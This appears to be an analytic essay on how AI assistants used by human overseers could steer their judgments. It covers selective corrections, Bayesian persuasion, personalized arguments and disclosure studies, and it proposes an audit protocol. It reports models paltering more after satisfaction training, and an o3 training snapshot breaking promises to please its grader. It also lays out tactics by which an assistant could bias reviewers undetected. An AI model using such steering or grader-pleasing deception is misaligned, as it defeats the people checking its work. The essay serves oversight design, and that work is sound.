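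The researchers also estimated what the model internally treated as true, and this changed much less than what it told customers. Training had apparently made the model less likely to report the truth, rather than less able to recognize it. Meanwhile, the share of responses that received a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%.

Paltering misleads people with true statements, so a company that checked only for false ones would miss it. In the virtual shop, it became 57.8% more frequent after training. Before training, it was about as harmful to customers' decisions as claims made without evidence. After training, the harm associated with it had nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading talk in the study.

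These figures depend on another language model's judgment of what counts as paltering. That model usually agreed with the majority of human raters, but the raters agreed very little with each other. The shop was an extreme case, since the same training increased paltering by only 7.9% in a broader set of advice tasks. Developers also don't train commercial models for customer satisfaction alone.

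### What a larger model does for its grader

More recent evidence comes from a much larger model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. They wanted to know how much the model's behavior depended on what it believed would score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work during training.

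A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, because the grader mostly rewards what the developers want. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

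In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was highly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and it usually broke its word when it believed the opposite, even though the documents said its developers wanted honesty. The early snapshot's behavior depended much less on the grader. The gap also widened in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

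The pattern extended beyond honesty to trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the researchers set the grader against other parties on these matters, later snapshots sided with the grader more on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, although the trend was weak or mixed on some tasks. When the conflict was between users and the company's leadership, without a grader, behavior changed comparatively little during training.

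These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The snapshots are not the o3 model OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training could instead teach a model what its graders want to see, without changing its goals. They also acknowledge that their invented documents might have altered the model in unintended ways.

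The grader in these tests was a program, and none of the models was helping a person judge another AI system's work, so expecting the same behavior from an overseer's assistant is an extrapolation. But if the reviewer's approval served as the assistant's grade, a model like the late snapshot might be honest with her only when it believed honesty would win her approval. Her employer would then learn little from seeing it behave well on cases where she can easily check the answer, because honesty is rewarded in those cases.

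## Selective and personalized correction

An assistant can be honest in every message and still steer a reviewer by choosing which of her mistakes to mention. Selective correction means correcting only the errors whose correction moves her verdicts in a chosen direction. It can steer her even while making her more accurate.

### Correcting one kind of error

Suppose the billing reviewer checks 100 code changes, 60 of them sound and 40 flawed. Working alone, she wrongly rejects 16 sound changes and wrongly approves 16 flawed ones, so she gets 68 right and approves 60 in total. Suppose her assistant can recognize her mistakes, and its reminders halve whichever kind of error they address. The table shows the result if the assistant sends reminders about both kinds of error or only one. The last two columns give her discrimination (d′) and her threshold (c).

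| Reminders about | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful approvals | Right verdicts | Approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 16 | 16 | 68 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| **Both kinds of error** | 8 | 8 | 84 | 60 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| **Wrongful rejections only** | 8 | 16 | 76 | 68 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| **Wrongful approvals only** | 16 | 8 | 76 | 52 | 1.46 | −0.11 |

If the assistant mentions only wrongful rejections, every reminder is true and the reviewer gets eight more verdicts right. But all eight are extra approvals, and she still approves the same 16 flawed changes. The assistant's maker might be happy with that, particularly if it also sells the coding agent whose work she is checking. An assistant that mentioned only wrongful approvals would make her just as accurate, but she would approve 52 changes instead of 68. An employer who looked only at accuracy would rate the two assistants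 equally.

Accuracy also weights the two kinds of error equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Suppose letting a flawed change reach customers does five times as much harm as sending back a sound one. If a wrongful rejection counts as 1 unit of harm, the reviewer's errors total 96 units without reminders and 48 with reminders about both kinds of error. Reminders about wrongful rejections alone reduce the total only to 88, which is a sixth of the possible reduction. Reminders about wrongful approvals alone reduce it to 56.

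Her d′ rises in all three cases, and the two one-sided assistants differ mainly in c. An employer needs cases with known answers to calculate c. Even then, a shift in c doesn't show who wanted it.

Honesty limits this kind of steering, because an assistant that corrects only real mistakes can lower the number of approvals no further than 44 and raise it no higher than 76. If the reviewer made only four errors of each kind, the range would shrink to between 56 and 64. Reviewers who make more errors need the assistant's corrections more, but the assistant can also use those corrections to steer them further.

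An even-handed assistant corrects the same share of each kind of error, even if that means sending more reminders in one direction than the other. Suppose another reviewer approves 76 changes, 24 of them wrongly, and wrongly rejects 8 sound ones. If the assistant halves both kinds of error, it corrects 12 approvals and 4 rejections, and her approvals fall to 68. Most of the corrections push her toward rejecting, but only because most of her errors were approvals.

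An assistant that reminds an overseer of many of her mistakes can mislead her by staying silent about the others, much as a palterer misleads with true statements. She will start to take the absence of a reminder as a sign that she is right. When she approves a flawed change and no message appears, she may feel more confident than she would have without an assistant. If she ignored the silence, one could fairly say that the assistant did nothing wrong, since she would have made the mistake anyway.

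### How far honest evidence can move a rational judge

One-way reminders work best on a reviewer who doesn't know what triggers them. If she knew they came only after wrongful rejections, she would stop taking silence after an approval as reassurance. But a result from economics shows that an assistant can steer even a reviewer who knows exactly how the help works and reasons perfectly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose what to investigate but must by law report the full outcome honestly. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if she comes to think it is at least 50%. She revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

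The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose 30% of a coding agent's changes are safe. The reviewer knows this and approves a change if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Someone who wants approvals designs the tests she relies on and truthfully reports every result. The reviewer knows how often the tests pass safe and unsafe changes.

With no tests, she rejects all 100 changes. With a perfect test, she approves the 30 safe ones. The designer can do better with a test that is deliberately imperfect. Suppose it passes all 30 safe changes and also x of the 70 unsafe ones. When a change passes, the chance that it is safe is

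30 / (30 + x)

At least 50% of the changes that pass are safe as long as no more than 30 unsafe ones pass. The designer therefore chooses a test that passes all 30 safe changes and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The reviewer approves all 60, although half are unsafe. A test that tries only one refund might work like this, because it would pass every safe change and also the unsafe ones that fail only on the second refund.

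No other honest test can win more approvals. Some results make the reviewer more confident that a change is safe and others make her less confident, but her beliefs have to average out to the 30% she started with. If she approves a share A of the changes and is at least 50% sure each time, then

A × 0.50 ≤ 0.30, so A ≤ 0.60

In general, the most the designer can get is the initial belief divided by the confidence she requires to approve. If she required at least 80% confidence, the limit would be 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%.

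The test does not improve her accuracy. Without it, she rejects everything and is right about the 70 unsafe changes. With it, she is right about the 30 safe changes she approves and the 40 unsafe ones she rejects, again 70 in total. She has no reason to ignore the test, but all the benefit goes to the designer. Nobody has hidden anything from her and her reasoning is faultless, so many accounts of manipulation would not cover this case.

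Kamenica and Gentzkow also show when a persuader can expect to gain. The judge must not already be doing what the persuader wants, and a small change in her belief must not change her decision. Bad news then does not hurt him, because she would have decided against him anyway. If the reviewer had started out 60% sure that changes from this agent were safe, she would have approved them all, and the designer would have preferred to run no tests.

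The designer's gain also depends on the reviewer answering yes or no. If she instead reported a probability, and the designer's reward rose in proportion to it, no choice of test would help the designer, because her probabilities would average 30% whatever the test. This is an argument for collecting probabilities from overseers, although someone eventually has to turn them into decisions, and the designer could then design the test around that person's cutoff.

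### What the theory assumes

The 60% figure depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them doesn't always favor the reviewer.

The designer has to know what the reviewer believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, which tells him little about how many are guilty. If the judge was only 50% sure of guilt at each conviction and certain of innocence at each acquittal, 20% of defendants are guilty. If she was certain of guilt at each conviction and just under 50% sure of it at each acquittal, the share is close to 70%. An assistant that knows only how often a reviewer approves changes is in the same position. It would learn much more if the reviewer told it how confident she was in each decision.

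The designer also has to know how confident the overseer must be to approve a change. The designer's best test makes her only just confident enough, so slightly underestimating her threshold ruins it. If she requires 60% confidence and a pass makes her only 50% confident, she rejects all 100 changes. A careful designer would therefore leave a margin. A test whose passes made her 60% confident would lead to 50 approvals, still more than the 30 from a perfect test.

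Any independent check has a similar effect. If the reviewer can run two partial refunds herself, she can find some of the unsafe changes among the 60 that passed. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's basic model, the judge gets no information except what the prosecutor's investigation produces, much like an overseer who relies entirely on one assistant.

The model also requires the designer to report every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors, for example, must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials in advance if they want to publish in major medical journals. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the outcome is the same if the designer can withhold results, provided that the judge knows which investigation the designer ran and can verify whatever the designer reports. This is because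 a rational judge would treat a missing result with suspicion.

Real reviewers are the biggest departure from the theory. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other rules of communication would let their persuader do better, but this limit holds only if the judge is rational and understands where the evidence came from. A hurried reviewer who treats any pass as proof of safety would approve all 100 changes if the designer gave her a test that passes them all.

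### Predicting how a particular person will err

An assistant that knew how a reviewer tends to err could tailor its corrections to her. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* divides the persuader's problem into identification (finding out what someone is like) and customization (fitting the message to that person). Language models might help with both.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested a form of identification on 1,648 people. A chatbot first asked them either easy yes-or-no questions, for instance about music, or harder ones that made them compare several artists and remember the details. It then gave them a classic decision problem. Three of the six problems tested framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes what people choose. The others tested status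 quo bias, the tendency to stay with what is already in place. In one, people chose between two teaching jobs, and some read that they already held one of them.

The demanding conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects and had no clear effect on status quo bias. This should concern designers of assistants, because a long, complicated exchange may make a reviewer more sensitive to the wording of whatever comes next, even if no one intends it.

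Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict each person's choice. Given only the problem and the person's demographic details, GPT-4.1 was right 47% of the time on one framing problem and 62% on an investment problem. Adding the earlier conversation raised its accuracy to 63% and 76%, respectively. The conversation didn't help on the other four problems, where accuracy with it ranged from 48% to 72%.

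However, these predictions were hardly personalized. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the model seems to have relied on the kind of conversation people had rather than on what they said.

GPT-4.1 was better at predicting groups. When simply told to act as a participant, it matched the human sample on whether a bias was present in 9 of 12 comparisons. The newer GPT-5 matched in only 4. A companion paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), also found that models reproduce the bias of a group, but it appears to use the same 1,100 people from the status quo experiments, so it adds little independent evidence.

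Pilli and Nallur warn that someone could use such predictions to exploit people's biases without collecting much personal data. Their results support this for groups more than for individuals. But a group prediction is often enough, since an assistant's default or the order of its comments can exploit a bias that most reviewers share. An assistant at work would also have far more data than one short chat provides. It might have seen hundreds of a reviewer's verdicts, how long she took over each, and which she changed after an objection. This experiment can't show how well a model would predict her errors from such a record.

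### Fitting the message to the person

The evidence on personalization is mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write short advertisements and political appeals to suit people's personalities, moral values or politics. People usually preferred the messages that matched them. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In one experiment, matching worked about as well when people knew that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

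Many of these tests compared a matching message with one aimed at a different kind of person, for example by showing an extravert one advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts. This can exaggerate the effect of personalization, because a badly matched message may work less well than a generic one. The last experiment made a fairer comparison, between personalized and generic advertisements. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. The difference for sneakers was not significant.

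*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit in a much larger study. The researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The models tried to move people toward an assigned position in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

The researchers personalized these conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and her reasons for it, training models on conversations that included personal details, or using a second model with access to those details to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

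Other changes increased persuasiveness far more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one case, it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

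These gains often came with a loss of accuracy. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model optimized in every way they studied would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, more than a hurried code reviewer could check, and that 30% of them would be inaccurate.

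Responding to the individual may still matter, even though personalization had a small effect. Models without personal data could also read and answer what people wrote, so the 0.43 points measure only what a personal profile adds to an ordinary conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and part of that advantage may come from answering each person's own objections. Matz and colleagues mostly tested short texts that couldn't respond to the reader, which leaves more for a profile to add. They also measured how much people liked an advertisement or said they would spend, and both may be easier to shift than a political opinion.

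### Personal details in a close decision

A more recent experiment found a large effect on decisions with no clear right answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three pharmaceutical stocks that were about equally good investments. Each person then discussed the stocks with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers had given the model one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the person thought.

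For half of the participants, the model tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their job, income, household and age. It used the same evidence and sequence of arguments for everyone. With tailoring, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the tailored group moved further toward the model's ranking. In groups of this size, the true difference could be about 12 to 36 percentage points. Matching the model's conversational style to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

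People noticed the tailoring and said that the model had influenced them more. But they didn't rate it as significantly more or less trustworthy, intelligent or correct than the other participants did. An employer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the effect. Those who initially disagreed most with the model moved furthest toward its ranking, although they also thought its advice was less sound. They moved further partly because they had more room to move.

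The result has limits. No money was at stake, and tailoring had no detectable effect on people's 0-to-100 ratings of how likely they were to invest in each stock. The personal details were also hard to miss, because the model had to mention one in every reply. The stocks were about equally good, so changing a ranking didn't necessarily make it worse.

Personal circumstances are a legitimate part of investment advice, because someone near retirement may have good reason to avoid risk. But in this experiment, the model connected the same kinds of personal facts to whichever ranking it had to defend. The reviewer's age and income don't affect whether the billing code computes the right balance, so an assistant would have no legitimate reason to bring them up.

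Raters are more exposed to manipulation than code reviewers because they often have no test to settle a close decision. Suppose a rater is choosing between a gentle and a blunt answer about a lost job, and her assistant knows she was once laid off herself. The assistant could argue for the gentle answer by reminding her how much kindness helped, or for the blunt one by reminding her how much time she lost to false hope.

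### Four questions about a correction

Knowledge about a person can also make help better, just as a good teacher knows how each student tends to go wrong. Four questions help distinguish useful correction from steering: what does the assistant know about the person, what triggers a correction, does the correction work in both directions, and who chose the target? The table applies these questions to four kinds of help.

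| | What it knows about her | Trigger | Direction | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Report on her track record** | Her verdicts on cases with known answers | A fixed date | Both | Her employer, openly |
| **Warning about haste** | How long she takes | An unusually fast verdict of either kind | Both | Her employer, openly |
| **One-way reminder** | Her draft verdict | Disagreement with the assistant | Toward the assistant's verdict | The assistant's maker |
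| **Tailored argument** | Her job, income and values | A conclusion fixed in advance | One | Whoever fixed the conclusion |

An assistant might know how the reviewer goes wrong, for example that she tends to miss errors in code that runs twice. This helps it find her mistakes. It might also know what changes her mind, for example that she gives in after a second objection. It could use that to change her mind equally well whether or not she is mistaken, so an assistant meant to improve her judgment has little need for it.

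The trigger is the hardest part to get right. Ideally, a correction would appear whenever she made a mistake, but on a real change the assistant doesn't know the right answer. Often its best evidence of a mistake is that she disagrees with it. A well-meant rule such as "warn her when she is probably wrong" can then turn into the one-way reminder. Designers can avoid this with triggers that don't depend on anyone's verdict, such as a very fast review or a case that nobody has tested. They can also have the assistant question a random sample of the verdicts it agrees with, so that she can't infer its opinion from being questioned.

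The direction of a correction should be judged together with its target. A company that knows its reviewers approve too much may reasonably want help that only makes them more suspicious, and it would bear the consequences if it were wrong. The same one-sided help is harder to defend if the assistant's maker chose the direction, especially if the maker profits from approvals.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai recommend that an AI adviser show what outcome it is promoting, whose objective that outcome serves, and how personal information changed its argument. This would answer the questions about knowledge and target, but it would not necessarily reveal the trigger. A reviewer can't work out the trigger from a single message, because she would also need to know when the assistant said nothing.

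### Feedback on a reviewer's own record

A report on the reviewer's track record is also highly personal, but it would do well on all four questions. Suppose her employer mixes 50 changes already known to be sound or flawed into her work over three months. The report shows that she approved 8 of the 20 flawed changes and rejected 3 of the 30 sound ones, and she can check each mistake herself. She receives it when she has no verdict pending, so it can't push her toward approving or rejecting any particular change. She decides for herself what to do about the pattern.

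A quarterly report would also get around the bias blind spot, because its evidence doesn't depend on introspection. It might show the overseer, for example, that seven of the eight flawed changes she approved were unusually tidy. The training game that reduced bias in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments included immediate feedback on practice decisions, but those results don't establish that a quarterly report would work as well.

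A small sample of an overseer's decisions gives only a rough estimate of her bias. If she approved 8 of 20 flawed changes, her true rate of wrongful approval could be from about 20% to 60%. A confident statement that she is "too lenient on refunds", based on two or three cases, would probably reflect chance. Whoever selects the cases can also steer her, as a one-sided set of practice cases could.

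A reviewer's error record is sensitive because it shows which flaws she is likely to miss. Suppose she misses 60% of refund errors and 20% of security errors, and a colleague does the reverse. If a company sends each of them the changes that suit her strengths, they miss 20% of the flaws. A system optimizing for approvals could instead send each of them the changes she is worst at checking, and they would miss 60%, without the system communicating with either of them. An employer therefore has good reason to keep such records away from any AI system whose work these people check, and from any assistant that is rewarded for approvals.

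### One assistant for many reviewers

An employer might hope that other reviewers will catch whatever one steered reviewer misses. How well this works depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers judge every change, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

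So the majority of three independent reviewers is right 89.6% of the time. If the reviewers always err on the same changes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone.

A shared assistant can anchor reviewers, as the AI review did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. If all three reviewers start from the same comments, they are likely to overlook the same flaws.

An assistant can therefore make every reviewer more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose it raises the accuracy of each of three reviewers from 80% to 85% but makes them all err on the same cases. If their errors were independent before, the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 89.6% to 85%. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show only the individual improvement.

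The employer would also lose disagreement among reviewers as a sign of which changes to check more closely. Independent reviewers all agree on 52% of changes, and they are right in about 98% of those cases. They split on the rest. Reviewers who always err together never split, and their unanimous verdicts are right only 80% of the time.

A shared assistant that corrects raters selectively would bias them in the same direction. Averaging their ratings wouldn't remove this bias, and training can amplify it. Personalization could make the bias harder to see. If the assistant gives three raters different reasons to prefer the same answer, each suited to the person, they may take their agreement as a sign that the answer is good, when they agree because the assistant steered each of them toward it.

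Giving one of the three reviewers a different assistant, or none, doesn't restore the majority's accuracy. If the other two always agree, they outvote her whenever she disagrees, and the group is still right on only 80% of changes. But if her errors are independent of theirs, she disagrees with them on 32% of changes, and when all three agree, they are right 94% of the time. Their employer would gain more by investigating the disagreements than by counting votes.

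## Disclosure and other safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to tell the overseer what the assistant is doing. Her employer could warn her that the assistant may be biased, label messages that serve someone else's interest, or publish the rule that triggers a reminder. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors were no better at resisting bad advice when they knew their bank had a stake in their choice. More explicit warnings have had mixed results in other studies.

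### Warnings that changed little

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had people write short essays with an autocomplete tool that favored one side of a public question. The two experiments involved 2,582 people. In the first, on standardized testing in schools, the tool suggested phrases of about 24 words. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the tool moved opinions almost half a point toward its side on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

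In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," senior author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

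*Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, offers a possible explanation. Suggestions arrived while writers were still working out what to say and anchored the ideas that came next. An assistant that drafts the billing reviewer's comments on the refund change might therefore influence her verdict even if she deletes every draft.

Labels did little better in an online bookshop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog of 5,495. The software picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books afterward, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

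| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Search engine, sponsored books first** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| **Chatbot, sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade and hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points, and the comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers ran the labeled version a few weeks later. Even so, most people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them.

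The labels told people which books the chatbot was promoting, but not how. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly correlated with how much the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Because the chatbot chose its own tactics, the correlation doesn't show that this treatment caused those choices. This tactic would matter to a rater comparing two answers, because an assistant could promote one just by finding small faults in the other.

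*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that stayed on screen throughout the conversation. The 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not significantly reduce their belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

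Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see an AI but not how much it influences them, and that labels may give a false sense of protection. But both effects were small, and they differed less than this conclusion suggests. People's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance but is not much less than the fall in trust.

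### Warnings that worked, and what they may cost

The best evidence for warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued about politics, usually against the participant's view. Some participants first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt such systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively. The warning cut the average change in attitude by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

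In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This worked about as well as the general warning. The Bayreuth disclosure left out the direction, and Orchinik and Rand's result gives no evidence that including it would help, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

It's unclear why this warning worked when the others didn't. People in a political argument may find it easier to resist a chatbot they recognize as an opponent than one that finishes their sentences, recommends a novel or takes their side in a quarrel. An overseer's assistant is more like the helpful chatbots, since it appears to be helping.

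A warning can also weaken good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to stay truthful while trying to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. When people first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the correction was 28% less effective, and the share who fully reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. These people also wrote and argued more, which would look like careful oversight to anyone reading the transcript.

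Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on accurate persuasion, though they say future work should. The warning halved the chatbot's influence, but it may have done so just by making people less willing to believe the chatbot, whether or not its claims were accurate.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify tissue samples for an invented disease by the color of most of the cells. The task had right answers and was easy to do alone, but participants were helped by a biased AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias in later decisions made without it. But people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI, so in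 this task, removing the AI would have prevented more errors than the warnings did.

### Covert persuasion in daily use

Covert influence might be less of a threat if it were weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

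The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert campaign and 0.36 for the open conversation.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of labeling, because the covert and open conversations differed in much more than openness. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who encountered the topic more often were no more persuaded, so brief asides seem to persuade weakly even when people see them.

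An overseer's assistant wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up, because every conversation is about the case she is judging. Another experiment by Velez and colleagues, run before the eight weeks began, is closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it favorably to some and gave others a balanced picture. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and participants hadn't been told about the slant.

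Velez and colleagues also found a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But a code reviewer usually can't switch assistants, because her employer chose the one she uses. Her trust may not fall either, since users of the covert chatbot trusted the platform as much as the other participants did.

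### What disclosure secures

Disclosure can make consent meaningful, and it gives outsiders a standard to check the assistant against. If the billing assistant's maker publishes the rule that triggers a reminder, anyone with the records can see whether the software follows it. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion by chatbots has to appear in their answers, so independent auditors could find it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes.

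That kind of audit would miss a one-way reminder, because the wording can be the same every time and the bias is in when the assistant gives it. An auditor also needs a record of the occasions when the assistant didn't give the reminder.

Disclosure doesn't reliably protect the reviewer's verdict. Warnings often failed to reduce an AI's influence, and where they succeeded, the researchers did not show that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. But the researchers in these experiments didn't tell people what had triggered a particular message. Unlike a general warning that the assistant may be biased, a message such as "This reminder appears because no test covers the refund function" gives the reviewer something specific to check.

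### A protocol for overseer-facing assistants

The following protocol is a synthesis. Its parts have varying degrees of experimental support, but nobody has tested them together.

1. The overseer examines the case and records a verdict and her confidence in it. The assistant has not yet given an opinion, and it never sees her confidence, which would help it work out how to move her.
2. A separate program decides whether a reminder appears, using published triggers. It has no access to the verdict the assistant favors. A trigger might be an unusually quick review, a changed function that no test covers, or a random draw.
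3. The reminder names the likely bias and a way to check for it. For example, it might tell the billing reviewer that she took two minutes over a change that usually takes ten, that people in a hurry tend to miss repeated actions, and that she could run one. The wording is the same whether she was about to approve or reject.
4. She decides again. She can keep her first verdict without having to justify it.
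5. The system logs both verdicts, her confidence, the time she took, the trigger, the exact message and the version of the assistant. It also logs the cases in which no message appeared.
6. A random share of cases gets no help at all, so that the employer can see what the assistant does to her verdicts.
7. Known-answer cases, mixed in with the ordinary ones, measure d′ and c with and without help.
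8. An outside party with access to the logs, instructions and triggers audits the changes in both directions. It counts how many approvals became rejections and how many rejections became approvals, and on known-answer cases how many of each were right.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the first step. In the experiment, trainee teachers chose a plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom situations, with AI advice that was misleading half the time. When the advice was misleading, those who had recorded their own answer before seeing the advice had 1.9 times the odds of getting both parts right.

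A trigger that doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion can still bias the reviewer in one direction. Suppose she approves changes faster than she rejects them, as most people probably do, since a rejection needs an explanation. A warning about quick reviews would then appear mostly on approvals and make her stricter without anyone intending it. The employer could reduce this effect by comparing the time she spends on each approval with her usual time for approvals, and likewise for rejections. Other triggers may be biased in ways nobody anticipates, so the protocol includes an audit even when the triggers look neutral.

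### What an audit costs

Suppose the billing assistant corrects only wrongful rejections and raises the reviewer's approvals from 60% to 68%. To detect this, her employer compares cases in which she had help with cases in which she didn't. The number of cases needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that an assistant with no effect would set off a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the audit would catch a real shift of this size four times in five. With these figures,

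n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2176) / 0.0064 ≈ 560

The audit therefore needs about 1,120 cases. A reviewer who handles 20 changes a day would take 56 working days to review them. Ten reviewers could finish in about six days if the assistant affects them similarly. The table shows how much work some other checks would take, using the error rates from the earlier example of selective correction.

| What the audit should detect | Cases per arm |
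|---|---|
| **Approvals rise from 60% to 68%** | 560 ordinary cases |
| **Approvals rise from 60% to 64%** | 2,300 ordinary cases |
| **Wrongful approvals fall from 40% to 20%** | 80 flawed known-answer cases |
| **Wrongful rejections fall from 26.7% to 13.3%** | 140 sound known-answer cases |

Half of the cases in such an audit get no help, which is a drawback if the assistant is good. The employer could instead withhold help from one case in ten, but would then need about 3,200 cases in total to detect the same eight-point shift.

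A more serious problem is that a dishonest maker can steer only some cases. If the assistant raises approvals by eight points on a tenth of the changes, the overall rate rises by 0.8 points, and detecting that would take nearly 59,000 cases per arm. An auditor who guesses which changes the maker cares about, such as those written by its own coding agent, can test that group separately and again needs only 560 cases per arm. The auditor should choose these groups in advance, because testing enough groups will turn up a shift by chance.

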